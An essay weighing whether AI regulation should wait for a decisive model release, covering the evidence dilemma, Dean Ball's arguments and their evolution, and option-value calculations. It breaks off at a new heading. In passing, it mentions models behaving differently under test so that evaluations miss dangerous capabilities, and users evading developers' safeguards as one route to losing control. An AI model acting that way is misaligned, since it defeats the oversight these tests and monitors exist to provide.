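# Should AI regulation wait for a decisive model release, and how can one tell whether there is time to act?

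## The timing dispute and the terms it uses

One view on when to regulate the most capable AI models is that governments should wait for the next major release. On this view, if that model can guide an amateur through making a biological weapon, or break into the software that runs critical infrastructure, lawmakers will know what they are legislating against. If it can do neither, they will know that the rules drafted since 2023 were an overreaction.

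Opponents argue that a release settles much less than this. Experts will still disagree about what the new model can do, and a legislature that starts drafting on release day may finish after several more models have come out. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) takes a middle position, arguing that governments should avoid overregulating in the short term while building the capacity to regulate competently if the need becomes clear. The dispute is therefore about both whether to wait and how to tell if there is still time to wait.

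### Models, releases and tests

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. "General-purpose" means that the same model can write code, summarise a contract and answer chemistry questions, whereas a spam filter does one job. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of US dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a research synthesis by more than 100 experts (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). The frontier changes quickly. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) listed Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek's R1 and OpenAI's o3 among the frontier models of March 2025, and newer models have since overtaken all three.

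The term has also had a more loaded meaning. *Frontier AI Regulation*, a 2023 white paper by Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, applied it to highly capable models that *could* have capabilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety. The group, which included staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, chose "could" because it wanted developers to assess the risks before anyone knew whether a particular model was dangerous. On that definition, anyone who calls a model a frontier model has already taken a side in the timing dispute. Defining the term by capability alone avoids this.

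A model release happens when a developer opens a model to outside users. The developer may have been using the model internally for weeks or months by then, and Bengio and colleagues note that leading companies have internal systems more capable than anything the public can use. A company can monitor how people use a model that runs on its own servers and cut off their access, but it cannot recall an open-weight model, whose learned parameters anyone can download. The diffusion lag is the time between the first model with a given capability and the wide availability of that capability, for instance in open-weight models.

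A capability evaluation tests what a model can do, as opposed to what it does in ordinary use. In one competition that Bengio and colleagues cite, an AI agent found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software. Such a score depends on both the model and its harness, the software around the model that determines which tools it can call, what memory it has and how many attempts it gets. A model does better at arithmetic with a calculator than without one, and changing the harness can change a score a great deal. Researchers also summarise many results as a time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in skilled-human working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. A model with a two-hour 50% horizon completes about half of the tasks that take a skilled person two hours.

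Developers and some laws require stronger safeguards when results like these show that a model has reached a stated level of ability, called a capability threshold. But performance in tests before release does not reliably predict a model's usefulness or risk in the world, a problem Bengio and colleagues call the evaluation gap. Benchmarks often overstate how useful a system is in practice, and tests can also miss a dangerous capability if the model behaves differently under test conditions.

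### How one release came to count as a test

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, and even nontechnical people could see the improvement. OpenAI reported that the model scored around the top tenth of test takers on a simulated bar exam, while its predecessor, GPT-3.5, had scored around the bottom tenth. Because OpenAI numbered its models, "GPT-5" became shorthand for the next jump of that size, whichever company made it. Soon after the turmoil on OpenAI's board in November 2023, an article in Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security, reported that policymakers in Washington were still reeling, that proposals were multiplying, and that a new generation of models trained with record computing power would probably arrive within the year.

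People who wanted regulation had pointed to the next generation of models. In their white paper, Anderljung and colleagues did not think that the models of 2023 posed severe risks to public safety, but they thought it prudent for regulators to assume that the next state-of-the-art models could. In a summary with the same title, Anderljung, Schuett and Trager called the probability ambiguous but high enough to justify targeted regulation, and conceded that the next generation might be less risky than they feared. Those who preferred to wait also looked to the next generation. In *The Timing of AI Regulation*, a 2024 essay in Hyperdimensional, the policy analyst Dean Ball named GPT-5 as the kind of model to watch. However, because the white paper had claimed only a probability of severe risk, one harmless model can lower that probability without refuting the claim.

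The shorthand also assumed that progress comes in generations, each from a much larger training run. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) pointed to growing evidence that this pattern was ending. It cited press reports that leading companies were struggling to build their next models by scaling up pretraining, the first stage of training and the one that uses the most computing power, though it acknowledged that others read the situation differently. A year later, Bengio and colleagues found that larger training runs still helped, but that a growing share of the improvement came from later refinement and from letting models use more computing power while they answer. If that is right, capability can rise a long way without any single release standing out as GPT-4 did, and a government waiting for "the next major model" must first decide which release would count as one.

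### The responses that critics call overreactions

People who say that governments, or those lobbying them, overreacted to GPT-4 often cite four measures or proposals from 2023 and 2024.

- The pause letter of March 2023. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not.
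- President Biden's executive order of October 2023, number 14110. It used the Defense Production Act, a law that gives the president powers over industry, to make developers of the largest models report to the federal government; President Trump rescinded it in January 2025.
- The general-purpose model rules in the European Union's AI Act. They oblige developers to document their models, with further duties for models that pose "systemic risk". The Act set 2 August 2026 as the start of the European Commission's enforcement powers, a date noted in BISI's *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a commentary on the report by Bengio and colleagues.
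- California's SB 1047, a bill on catastrophic harms from very large models, on the order of $500 million in damage. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024.

These differ a good deal in legal force. The letter bound nobody, and SB 1047 never became law. Ball wrote in Hyperdimensional that the bill would not have covered any model then available to the public, so the dispute over it was almost entirely about models that did not yet exist. The bill still became a test of allegiance, and after the veto Kevin Frazier, a law professor, called it a "litmus test" on the Lawfare podcast.

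The word "overreaction" covers two complaints that are easy to confuse, one about timing and one about effectiveness. Ball argued that SB 1047 came too early. *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), an essay criticizing the white paper and the European Parliament's version of the AI Act, argued that rules of this kind may not help even if AI becomes powerful enough to be a catastrophic threat. A frightening new model would answer the complaint about timing but not the one about effectiveness, which it might make more pressing.

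### The evidence dilemma

Bengio and colleagues gave the timing problem its current name, the evidence dilemma. A government that acts early on thin evidence may entrench measures that do nothing or do harm, while one that waits for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to serious harm in the meantime. Their report makes no policy recommendations, so it doesn't say which error is worse.

The dilemma has two main sources. One is limited scientific understanding. Developers cannot always predict what a new model will be able to do, and nobody can yet reliably explain why a model produces a particular output. The other is that developers know things about their training data and internal tests that governments do not. Better science would not fix this, since much of the information is proprietary. Competition and slow institutions make the dilemma worse. Bengio and colleagues observe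 that the best systems improve noticeably from month to month, while major legislation typically takes years to draft, negotiate and implement.

How sharp the dilemma looks depends on what counts as evidence. If only observed harm counts, evidence about a future model cannot exist, and every rule made in advance is speculative. Bommasani and colleagues reject that standard. They also accept modelling, simulation, adversarial testing and the history of other technologies, because the science of AI evaluation is too immature to provide the equivalent of a medical trial. They recommend policies designed to produce evidence, such as disclosure requirements, whistleblower protection and adverse event reporting. Such rules make the choice between acting and waiting less stark, because they make waiting more informative. However, a legislature still has to pass them, and they still place some burden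 on developers.

### The Collingridge dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described this problem for technology in general in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. While a technology is young and easy to change, nobody knows enough about its harmful effects to justify controlling it. Yet "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, 2018). The evidence dilemma concerns what a government knows when it acts. Collingridge adds that the government's power to act shrinks while it learns, as firms, workers and customers organize around the technology and gain an interest in keeping it as it is.

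Societies have controlled some technologies well, so this cannot be literally true. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article on four decades of environmental and safety regulation, finds that the tension is real but far from absolute. Some new technologies cause harm through familiar mechanisms. Regulators made manufacturers clean up cars only after millions of dirty ones were on the road, but they could still catch up because chemists understood exhaust gases. The article cautions that late regulation counts as a success only where the damage is gradual and reversible. Nuclear power and civil aviation went well for a different reason, which is that their risks are confined to a limited number of facilities or standardised machines, run by competent organisations. Engineers could therefore build in layers of protection before accidents revealed the dangers.

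The same article counts diffuse, expansive and weakly defined technological capabilities among the hard cases, and general-purpose AI fits that description well. But AI is more like nuclear power in that only a handful of well-funded companies can train a frontier model. That advantage lasts only until a capability reaches models that anyone can download, so a government relying on it has roughly the length of the diffusion lag to act.

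Collingridge proposed remedies for his dilemma, including keeping several technical options open, making systems tolerant of error and preferring decisions that can be corrected later. Genus and Stirling complain that people cite the dilemma far more often than the remedies. Regulation can also be hard to correct. In a December 2025 interview, Ball told 80,000 Hours that his main worry was that trying to prevent a bad arrangement would lock society into one. The option value of waiting is what a government gains by postponing such a hard-to-reverse decision until it knows more.

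That gain has to be weighed against the lead time, which is the time from recognising a problem to having a binding rule in force. Suppose, for illustration, that the lead time is 24 months and the diffusion lag is nine months. A legislature that first recognises the danger on release day will have its rule in force 15 months after the capability has spread. To be ready in time, it would have had to start 15 months before the release, using evidence from weaker models. A trigger rule, or if-then commitment, is meant to avoid this problem. A government adopts the rule now, but the duties it imposes begin only when a stated condition is met, such as a model crossing a capability threshold.

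### Timeline

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| March 2023 | OpenAI releases GPT-4; the Future of Life Institute publishes the pause letter |
| July 2023 | Anderljung and colleagues publish *Frontier AI Regulation* |
| October 2023 | President Biden signs Executive Order 14110 |
| November 2023 | Governments meet at Bletchley Park for the first AI Safety Summit |
| May 2024 | Second summit, in Seoul |
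| August 2024 | The EU AI Act enters into force |
| September 2024 | Governor Newsom vetoes SB 1047 |
| January 2025 | President Trump rescinds Executive Order 14110; first *International AI Safety Report* |
| February 2025 | Third summit, in Paris |
| June 2025 | *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* |
| August 2025 | OpenAI releases GPT-5 |
| September 2025 | Governor Newsom signs SB 53, a transparency law for frontier developers |
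| February 2026 | Second *International AI Safety Report*; summit in India |
| August 2026 | Start date for the European Commission's enforcement powers under the AI Act |

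## The argument for waiting until a new model shows the danger

Ball wrote *The Timing of AI Regulation* in Hyperdimensional while California was debating SB 1047, a bill he considered premature. He said he wouldn't necessarily be shocked if evidence of catastrophic risk appeared soon, but he wanted lawmakers to wait for that evidence so they could write a bill around the most likely risks instead of guessing at them. He also thought the federal government was better suited than California to regulate frontier models, and a demonstrated danger would push it to act.

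Ball also worried about precedent, because a legislature that regulated AI on speculation might do the same to other promising technologies. AI research has stalled before, in periods known as AI winters, and credible researchers disagreed about whether it would stall again. Ball had hunches about this, but he didn't think anyone's hunches, including his own, could justify an expensive public policy.

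### The three beliefs

Supporters of SB 1047 replied that by the time a model demonstrates the danger, events will already be out of control. Ball answered that this reply makes sense only to someone who believes three things together:

1. Future models will leap from being unable to do much harm to being able to cause a catastrophe on the scale that SB 1047 had in view.
2. Those models will be uncontrolled.
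3. Policymakers will remain indifferent while this happens, probably over 6 to 18 months.

Ball found the leap the most plausible of these. The damage from a cyberattack depends more on the value of the target than on the attacker's skill, so a model that suddenly became useful for hacking could put valuable, poorly defended systems at risk. He thought something similar could happen with biological weapons, but considered that risk somewhat overrated because making a weapon also takes equipment and many practical steps.

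He spent most of the essay on control. He saw four ways to lose it and conceded that any one would be enough.

| How a dangerous model could escape control | Why Ball thought it unlikely |
|---|---|
| It is an open-weight model from the start | Closed developers, who keep their models on their own servers, led the frontier. Someone would have to spend billions of dollars on a dangerous model and then give it away |
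| A closed developer controls it poorly | Developers can monitor use and cut people off. Users would have to get around the model's safeguards, and their attempts leave a pattern that the developer can detect |
| Open-weight developers catch up and release a similar model | Companies such as Meta and Mistral have investors, employees and public attention to consider, and Meta had published detailed safety tests of its Llama 3.1 model |
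| A malicious actor trains one | Non-state groups would struggle to find the resources, and a hostile state would ignore a California law anyway |

Ball doubted that the government would respond with indifference. During the pandemic, he noted, the American government took radical control of daily life within weeks. He wrote that it struggles with slow problems such as the federal debt but reacts aggressively when it feels threatened. In an extreme case, it could use the Defense Production Act to seize the computers and intellectual property of every frontier developer. California's legislature had already advanced SB 1047 a long way without compelling evidence of danger, so he could not imagine it ignoring a model that provided such evidence.

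The essay concludes that if AI is on an exponential path to human-level general intelligence, the next generation of models should begin to show catastrophic potential, and governments may then need a new policy regime. If those models show no such potential, it argues, better and cheaper chatbots will not upend civilisation, and the law needs only modest changes, for instance on deepfakes.

### Whether the case against waiting needs all three

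Ball is right that several things must go wrong before waiting ends in disaster, but his opponents do not need beliefs as strong as the ones he lists. Most clearly, they do not need to assume that governments will be indifferent. Even a thoroughly alarmed government can have no binding rule in force when the 6 to 18 months run out. If a rule takes 24 months to come into force, as in the earlier illustration, a legislature that starts drafting on the first day will finish six months after the longest of Ball's windows has closed.

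Ball could answer that emergency powers work much faster than legislation, but that would weaken his argument that waiting allows for a precise bill grounded in evidence. The pandemic is an example of a government moving fast under threat, and he wrote that such a government tends to "lash out". Waiting will turn out well only if officials respond both quickly and carefully to a technology that has just frightened them.

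The danger may also grow gradually. That would give more warning, which helps a great deal if someone decides in advance what will count as a warning. Otherwise, each model is only a little more worrying than the one before, and no single release makes the case for acting much stronger.

Some loss of control is probably still necessary for a catastrophe, but it may be likelier than Ball's treatment suggests, because four unlikely routes can add up to a substantial risk. If the four are independent and each has a 10% chance, the chance of at least one happening is 34%. The list also leaves out the theft of a closed model's parameters, and it assumes that the open-weight developers who matter are companies like Meta and Mistral, whereas the Chinese company DeepSeek faces different pressures. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*, a podcast interview from June 2026, Ball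 acknowledged that he had wrongly predicted that DeepSeek's top model would be closed by the end of March 2026. He still expected DeepSeek to close its top model eventually, but thought that the Chinese state had so far worried more about labour issues than about catastrophic risk. His error shows how hard it is to predict what a fast follower will release, though it doesn't show that any open-weight model has catastrophic capabilities.

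### Multiplying the probabilities

Ball put no numbers on the three beliefs, but he reasons as if he were multiplying probabilities. If each belief is doubtful and a pessimist needs all three, the combination must be very doubtful. If each had a 30% chance of being true, for example, the product would be 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or 2.7%.

That calculation is correct only if the three events are independent, and they may well share a cause. Suppose there is a one-in-four chance that AI progress over the next few years is very fast. If it is, each event has a 90% chance, because developers have little time to fix weak safeguards and governments have little time to respond. If it isn't, each has a 10% chance. The overall chance of each event is still 30%, since 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.3. But the chance of all three together is 0.25 × 0.9³ + 0.75 × 0.1³, or about 18.3%, nearly seven times the first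 answer. So someone could agree with Ball about each belief separately and still think he is badly wrong about the combination.

Ball gives reasons to think the correlation runs the other way. He expected a frightening demonstration to make open-weight companies more cautious and governments more attentive. If a leap cuts the chance of government failure from 30% to 10% and leaves the rest unchanged, the product falls to 0.9%. The disagreement between Ball and his critics therefore depends on whether a leap in capability would be clear enough to alert governments in time, or so fast and disputed that they would respond too late.

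### What a harmless next generation would mean

The dichotomy also has a gap, because we can know that progress is exponential without knowing how far away the danger is. Suppose a dangerous task takes a skilled person 40 hours, the best current model has a time horizon of 5 hours, and the horizon doubles with each generation. The next two generations, at 10 and 20 hours, look harmless, and the third reaches 40. A government that took the 10-hour generation as proof that it needed little new law would stop preparing two generations before the danger arrived.

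Something like this happened after GPT-5. In September 2025, a month after its release, Ball told 80,000 Hours that he still thought governments could do small things but not yet take "big ambitious steps". In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced a model called Mythos, which it considered too dangerous for general release because of its hacking abilities. Ball wrote in *No to laissez-faire on AI, yes to a light touch* that Mythos was not especially surprising and was about on trend for a model of its size and computing power. If so, capabilities had been rising steeply all along, and GPT-5, the model he had named in 2024, did not settle whether they were. He had warned in the 2024 essay, though, that the next generation might be a broader system of which GPT-5 was only one part.

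### Why acting early can do lasting harm

Ball also thinks that acting early is dangerous, because "regulation invites path dependency", as he told 80,000 Hours. An early rule shapes what people build afterwards. His example was open-weight models. He first took up AI policy to defend them, since wide access might stop AI companies from gaining overwhelming power over everyone else. A safety rule that harmed open models could therefore worsen the concentration of power. He allowed that open models might turn out to be terrible, but his point was that nobody knew yet, and that a law could settle the question by accident.

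Early rules may also target the wrong thing. Ball discussed continual learning, a model's ability to pick up new skills while people use it. If developers achieve this by giving models an enormous working memory, the rules would need little change. But if they build models that update their own parameters as they work, the results of a test before release could be out of date a month later.

He had a similar objection to compute thresholds, which select models by how much computation was used to train them. The familiar threshold is 10²⁶ operations. Ball expected such thresholds to "age really poorly", and the trend toward letting models compute for longer while they answer supports him, because this can raise capability without adding to the training total. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed him, writes in his summary that Ball would rather regulate companies by their spending on research and development.

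Ball also distrusted the institutions that would enforce early rules. He argued that if a state creates a regulator for catastrophic risk, teachers' unions, actors and therapists will try to use its powers to protect jobs. He pointed to laws in Nevada and Illinois that let only humans provide mental health services.

These objections apply to some rules much more than to others, and Ball made exceptions. He supported early work on post-quantum cryptography, encryption that future quantum computers should not be able to break, because both the threat and the remedy are well defined. Wiblin lists transparency requirements and whistleblower protections as further exceptions, since they help in almost any future. Responding to one of Ball's posts, Stout (2026), in *AI Risk and the Very Large Hammer*, asked whether a proposed fix targets the point where the risk arises or just gives policymakers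 broad power. Path dependence is a good argument against granting such power, but a much weaker one against requiring developers to publish test results.

In the interview, Wiblin objected that the situation will keep changing, so a moment of clarity may never come. He said governments could pass early rules and improve them with experience. Ball replied that he might be 60% or 70% confident in a vision of the future and bet on it in financial markets, but that policies affecting many people require much more confidence. Ball is treating having no rule as the neutral choice, but a decision not to regulate also affects many people and, as Collingridge warned, can become hard to reverse.

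#### The ratchet

Jack Clark, an early supporter of regulation, made a related argument. He worked at OpenAI when it trained GPT-2, a language model that the company initially declined to release in full for fear of misuse, and later moved to Anthropic. In a 2024 retrospective, he warned that governments rarely give power back once they have it. *GPT-2 five years later* (Willison, 2024) quotes his conclusion that any power assigned today is "the floor of their power in the future". Clark added that people who understand the technology can foresee what will happen but have a poor record of predicting when, at what scale and how severely. By then, anyone could train a model of GPT-2's class for about $20.

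The ratchet doesn't always hold. President Biden's executive order lasted 15 months before his successor rescinded it, though an agency with its own statute, staff and budget would be harder to remove. More importantly, the ratchet also applies to emergency powers. If a government waits for a frightening model and then takes sweeping authority over the industry, it will tend to keep that authority. The ratchet is therefore a reason to keep powers narrow or give them an expiry date, whenever a government adopts them. It favours waiting only if the powers adopted later would be smaller, and Ball's pandemic example suggests that they would be larger. Clark still wanted governments to monitor AI capabilities systematically, which requires very little power.

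### How Ball's position changed

Late amendments to SB 1047 had already softened Ball's opposition. About a month later, OpenAI released o1-preview, a model trained to reason at length before answering. Ball told 80,000 Hours that using it convinced him that superhuman coding, or at least superhuman mathematical reasoning, was close. By September 2025 he supported SB 53. He also attributed his change of position to better mutual understanding with the people behind the earlier bill, and SB 53 required somewhat less of developers than SB 1047 had.

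The speed of improvement impressed him, and partly for that reason he accepted a law aimed at dangers still to come. His account does not mention any catastrophic capability in o1-preview. His reasoning was closer to the standard that SB 1047's supporters had proposed than to the one in his 2024 essay.

In 2026 he explained why he still opposes pauses and bans. His essay *2023*, named after the year in which he formed his views, argues that intelligence is not the only bottleneck on what an AI system can do. Even a superintelligent system would need experiments, capital and knowledge that nobody has written down, all of which take time. He added that if he believed an AI system could master molecular nanoengineering overnight, he would support banning AI development too. His argument therefore still depends mostly on how quickly AI could change the world. He can accept that a model might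 suddenly become useful to hackers, and he expects that some misuse may be catastrophic, but he does not accept that the world could change too abruptly for anyone to respond.

After the Mythos announcement, Ball went further and wrote that "the laissez-faire approach is unlikely to work". In the same article, he rejected two stronger alternatives. He argued that nationalising the frontier companies would threaten their access to private capital and to the foreign nationals who make up as much as half of their research staff. A licensing agency modelled on the Food and Drug Administration, he argued, would have to cover too many kinds of risk and would concentrate too much power. He proposed instead a national transparency standard, more money for federal testing, and a network of private organisations to check whether developers' safety claims are true.

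In 2024 Ball had counted on governments to react, but by June 2026 he was warning against overcorrection. On 12 June the Commerce Department placed two Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, under an export control, as The Free Press reported. Ball complained to The Cognitive Revolution that officials had imposed such controls with about 90 minutes' notice. He thought the decision reflected real security concern, but also politics and a lack of knowledge about frontier AI. He also feared that classified testing would leave a few officials to make choices that society as a whole should work out. In a passage quoted by Willison (2026), he added that developers recover much of a model's cost in its first few months on the market, so every week of delay is expensive.

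Dean Ball's move to OpenAI is relevant to his later statements. Axios' *AI scholar Dean Ball says he's heading to OpenAI* (2026) reported on 18 June that he would lead a new team there called Strategic Futures. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Dean Ball Joins OpenAI as Head of Strategic Futures* (2026) gave his start date as 6 July. His April article came before the announcement, but his remark about the drawbacks of delay appeared after it. He has said he will keep an independent public voice.

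Ball told The Cognitive Revolution that one of his reasons for joining was that developers will increasingly make the most consequential decisions before any public release, when they use new models internally to build the next ones. If he is right, a government that waits for a release will act after those decisions have been made.

### What "overreaction" means

A precaution can be reasonable given what people knew when they took it and still turn out to be unneeded. People who expect a harmless model to show that the rules and proposals of 2023 and 2024 were an overreaction are confusing an unneeded precaution with a bad decision. Such a model may show that a precaution was unneeded, but it is weak evidence that the people who took it judged badly.

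For example, officials might face a 10% chance of a harm costing $10 billion, which they can prevent with a rule costing $500 million. The expected loss is $1 billion, twice the cost of the rule, so adopting the rule is a good decision. Nine times out of ten, the harm would not have happened even without the rule, and the $500 million will look wasted. If the chance is really 1%, the expected loss is only $100 million and adopting the rule is a bad decision, even if it turns out to have prevented the harm.

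A critic who wants to show that officials overreacted therefore has to judge them by the evidence they had at the time. They may have ignored data pointing to the lower figure, or overlooked a cheaper measure that would have worked as well. Most of Ball's criticism of SB 1047 in 2024 was of this sort, and whether it was right doesn't depend on what later models can do.

He also made a weaker argument from hindsight. He told 80,000 Hours that not much had been lost, because there had been no catastrophic incident that SB 1047 would have avoided. But only a year had passed since the veto. If the bill's supporters put the chance of such an incident in that year at 5%, and its opponents put it at 0.5%, then both sides expected a year without one, with probabilities of 95% and 99.5%. Such a year therefore shifts the odds between the two views by less than 5%. Anyone who says that Mythos vindicated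 SB 1047 would likewise need to show that the evidence of 2024 justified the bill and that its provisions would have helped.

One weakness of judging a decision by what people knew is that people disagree about the stakes. Clark observed in *Import AI 410* that many people who go into AI policy do so because they believe AI could literally end the world. With a loss that large, even a tiny probability can make almost any rule look reasonable. The test is useful only if advocates give estimates that others can examine and dispute.

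### Why successful precaution looks unnecessary

A precaution that prevents a disaster also removes the evidence that it was needed. Mythos may become an example. Instead of releasing the model generally, Anthropic set up Project Glasswing, in which companies including JPMorgan Chase, Apple and Microsoft work to patch the security holes the model finds. Ball noted that some people already doubted the model was so dangerous. If the patches work and no major attack follows, the doubters will see an expensive precaution and no disaster, just as they would if the danger had never existed.

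Good records can help tell these cases apart. Anthropic and its partners could list the security holes they found, how serious each was and whether attackers were likely to find it without the model. Researchers could compare organisations that patched with those that did not, and developers could publish the misuse attempts their monitoring blocked.

Without evidence of this kind, anyone can defend any rule, however useless, by saying that the rule is why nothing happened. Supporters of the pause letter and SB 1047 can't use this defence, because neither ever had legal force. At most, they can argue that public pressure led developers to strengthen their safeguards voluntarily, and they would need evidence for that too.

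### Warnings that did not come true

Advocates can lose credibility when a danger they warned about does not appear, even if it is unfair to judge them in hindsight. Leicht (2024), a policy specialist at the think tank KIRA, warned of this "boy-who-cried-wolf" effect in *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy*, though he accepted that strong evidence supported the risks. Policy organisations usually said that any one danger might well not occur. But restrictive rules need a vivid justification, and after hurried meetings and press coverage, decision-makers could easily remember the dire scenario without the caveat. Some, for example, came away with a more urgent sense of the risk from AI-assisted pathogens than the evidence justified. When later evidence suggested that current biological risks were limited, advocates who had relied on the example lost credibility.

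Rules about future dangers are also unpopular because people face the paperwork now and see no benefit for years. Leicht thought the campaigns after ChatGPT's release in 2022 had left behind an organised opposition that would assemble faster next time. He thought advocates might have done better to concentrate on the AI Safety Institutes, government bodies that build expertise on advanced models. These met much less resistance, and their recommendations would carry weight once the risks became more concrete.

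Leicht's point is about persuasion and doesn't show that the warnings were unreasonable. A well-founded warning of a 10% danger fails to come true nine times out of ten, and the person who gave it may then lose as much credibility as someone who made the danger up. Judging forecasters on many warnings is fairer. If a forecaster gives fifty independent warnings at 10% each and none comes true, the forecaster very likely exaggerated, because an accurate one would have such a run only about 0.5% of the time. But this check is possible only if the warnings come with dates and probabilities.

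Leicht's advice also depends on an assumption similar to Ball's. Leicht expected risks to grow fairly smoothly, with medium-sized harms alerting governments before the worst harms became possible. He conceded that his case is less persuasive if capabilities jump without such warnings.

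## When waiting is worth its cost

Ball and Leicht both advise patience, which is good advice only if a government learns something by waiting and can still act on what it learns. Economists have studied this trade-off since the 1970s, at first for wild land and pollution, and a few have recently extended that work to AI. Their models show which facts determine whether a particular AI rule is wise, but they can't settle the question.

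### Two kinds of irreversibility

Arrow and Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974) gave one of the founding arguments for waiting. People who leave a valley wild this year can still flood it for a reservoir next year, but they can't undo the flooding afterwards. As a Maxwell School reading list summarises the result, irreversible conversions of this kind should be slower when the future value of what they destroy is uncertain.

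Suppose, for example, that a reservoir is worth 10, and the wild valley it would flood will turn out to be worth either 0 or 18, with equal chances. The valley's expected value is 9, so flooding it now looks slightly better. But someone who waits to find out can build the reservoir if the valley is worth 0 and keep the valley if it is worth 18, for an average of 14. The extra 4, minus any loss from the delay, is the option value of waiting. It exists even for someone who is not averse to risk.

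Both sides of the AI dispute can use this argument for delaying irreversible steps. People worried about open-weight models can apply it to publishing a dangerous model, while Ball can apply it to passing the law, because he fears that early rules will lock in a bad arrangement.

Pindyck's *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy* (working paper 1998, journal version 2000) puts both kinds of irreversibility into one model. A power company that installs equipment to clean its exhaust can't get the money back if the pollution turns out to be harmless, and this sunk cost is a reason to wait. But some pollution stays in the environment for decades, so early action also brings a "sunk benefit" that later action can't recover. This is a reason to act sooner, sometimes even when an ordinary cost-benefit comparison goes against the rule.

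In Pindyck's main numerical example, a rule ending emissions of 300,000 tons a year costs $2 billion. Each ton in the environment does $20 of harm a year, and that figure may rise or fall unpredictably. By his formulas, an ordinary cost-benefit test would approve the rule at any harm above $16 a ton, but the government should wait until the harm reaches $32. At $20, adopting the rule immediately would bring a net gain of about $0.5 billion, while keeping the option to adopt it later is worth $0.78 billion. Longer-lasting damage justifies acting at a lower level of harm. The example assumes that 2% of the pollutant disappears each year, and if none did, the threshold would fall to about $21. A later note, *A remark on R.S. Pindyck*, found a mistake in his treatment of quadratic environmental costs but confirmed the linear case, which these figures use.

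In Pindyck's model, more uncertainty always means more delay. Adopting a rule commits society to its full cost, while waiting another month adds only one more month of pollution, so a short delay never allows a large harm. Some harms from AI may also build up gradually, such as a decline in what students learn. But if a developer publishes the parameters of a dangerous model during that month, much of the harm may become unavoidable at once. Pindyck also assumed that society could recover none of a rule's cost, which he acknowledged may be extreme. *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) draws a similar distinction for climate policy. Waiting can be best when scientists learn fast and the climate changes slowly, but slow learning and fast tipping points favour early action.

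### A worked example

In an illustrative example, a rule costs 10 and, if the government adopts it now, prevents a harm of 100 that would otherwise occur with a probability of 0.2. Never acting has an expected cost of 20, so the rule passes the ordinary cost-benefit test.

The government could also wait for the next model release. Suppose that the release will show for certain whether the danger is real. Four times out of five there is no danger, and the government pays nothing. Otherwise it pays 10 for the rule and also suffers whatever harm the late rule fails to prevent. If *e* is the share of the harm that late action still prevents, the expected cost of waiting is:

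0.2 × (10 + 100 × (1 − *e*))

If late action prevents 90% of the harm, waiting costs 4. That is 6 less than acting now, so the option value of waiting is 6. If late action prevents only 40%, waiting costs 14 and the government should act now. The two choices cost the same at 60%. Waiting can therefore be the wrong choice even when the government is certain to learn the truth, because *e* depends on whether the government can get a rule into force before the capability spreads.

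*Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), a study of how firms should time their adoption of AI, cites earlier research warning that a postponed decision is a real option only if there will be a meaningful choice to make later. A legislature with no expert staff and no agreement on what evidence would change its mind may not have such a choice. If it could do nothing useful after the release, *e* would be zero, and waiting would lead to the same loss of 20 as never acting.

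#### Missed dangers and false alarms

A release may also fail to reveal a danger that is really there. How clear releases are in practice is a separate question, but the calculation shows how clear they need to be. Suppose that the release reveals a real danger with probability *q*, and that the government does nothing if it sees no danger. With *e* at 0.9, a danger that the government detects costs it 20 in total, and one that it misses costs 100. The expected cost of waiting becomes:

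0.2 × (20 × *q* + 100 × (1 − *q*))

At *q* = 0.7 this is 8.8, so waiting is still better, but by much less than before. At *q* = 0.6 it is 10.4, and waiting is worse. The break-even point is *q* = 0.625. The government therefore shouldn't wait for a signal that misses four in ten real dangers, even though late action would prevent nine-tenths of the harm.

False alarms also raise the expected cost of waiting. If a harmless model looks dangerous, the government adopts a rule it doesn't need, at a cost of 10. When this happens with probability *f*, it adds 0.8 × *f* × 10 to the expected cost. At *q* = 0.7, a false-alarm rate of 15% is enough to cancel the advantage of waiting.

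| Share of harm that late action prevents (*e*) | Chance of detecting a real danger (*q*) | Chance of a false alarm (*f*) | Cost of waiting (acting now costs 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| 0.6 | 1 | 0 | 10 |
| 0.4 | 1 | 0 | 14 |
| 0.9 | 0.7 | 0 | 8.8 |
| 0.9 | 0.6 | 0 | 10.4 |
| 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.15 | 10 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 8 |

The last row shows that a test that raises false alarms can be better than one that never does. The test in that row detects 90% of dangers but raises an alarm over three in ten harmless models. Waiting costs 8 with this test, compared with 10.4 with a test that detects 60% of dangers and raises no false alarms. The advantage holds as long as a false alarm costs less than 20, twice the cost of the ordinary rule. If a frightened government reacts to false alarms with something more expensive than that, the test without false alarms is better.

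#### Preparing instead of waiting

A government can also choose a middle course between acting and waiting. In *Pilot Early, Commit Late*, a firm can wait, commit fully, or pay a limited amount for a pilot. Waiting costs the firm nothing now but teaches it little about using AI in its own organisation. A pilot is worth paying for because it enables the firm to do more with the technology if it later deploys it.

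For a government, the equivalent might be hiring people who can test models or drafting a rule in advance. Suppose that spending 1 on preparation raises the share of harm that late action prevents from 40% to 80%. With a perfect signal, waiting would then cost 7, including the 1 spent on preparation, compared with 10 for acting now and 14 for waiting unprepared. If preparation raised the share only to 50%, waiting would cost 13 in total, and acting now would be better.

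### Economic models of AI

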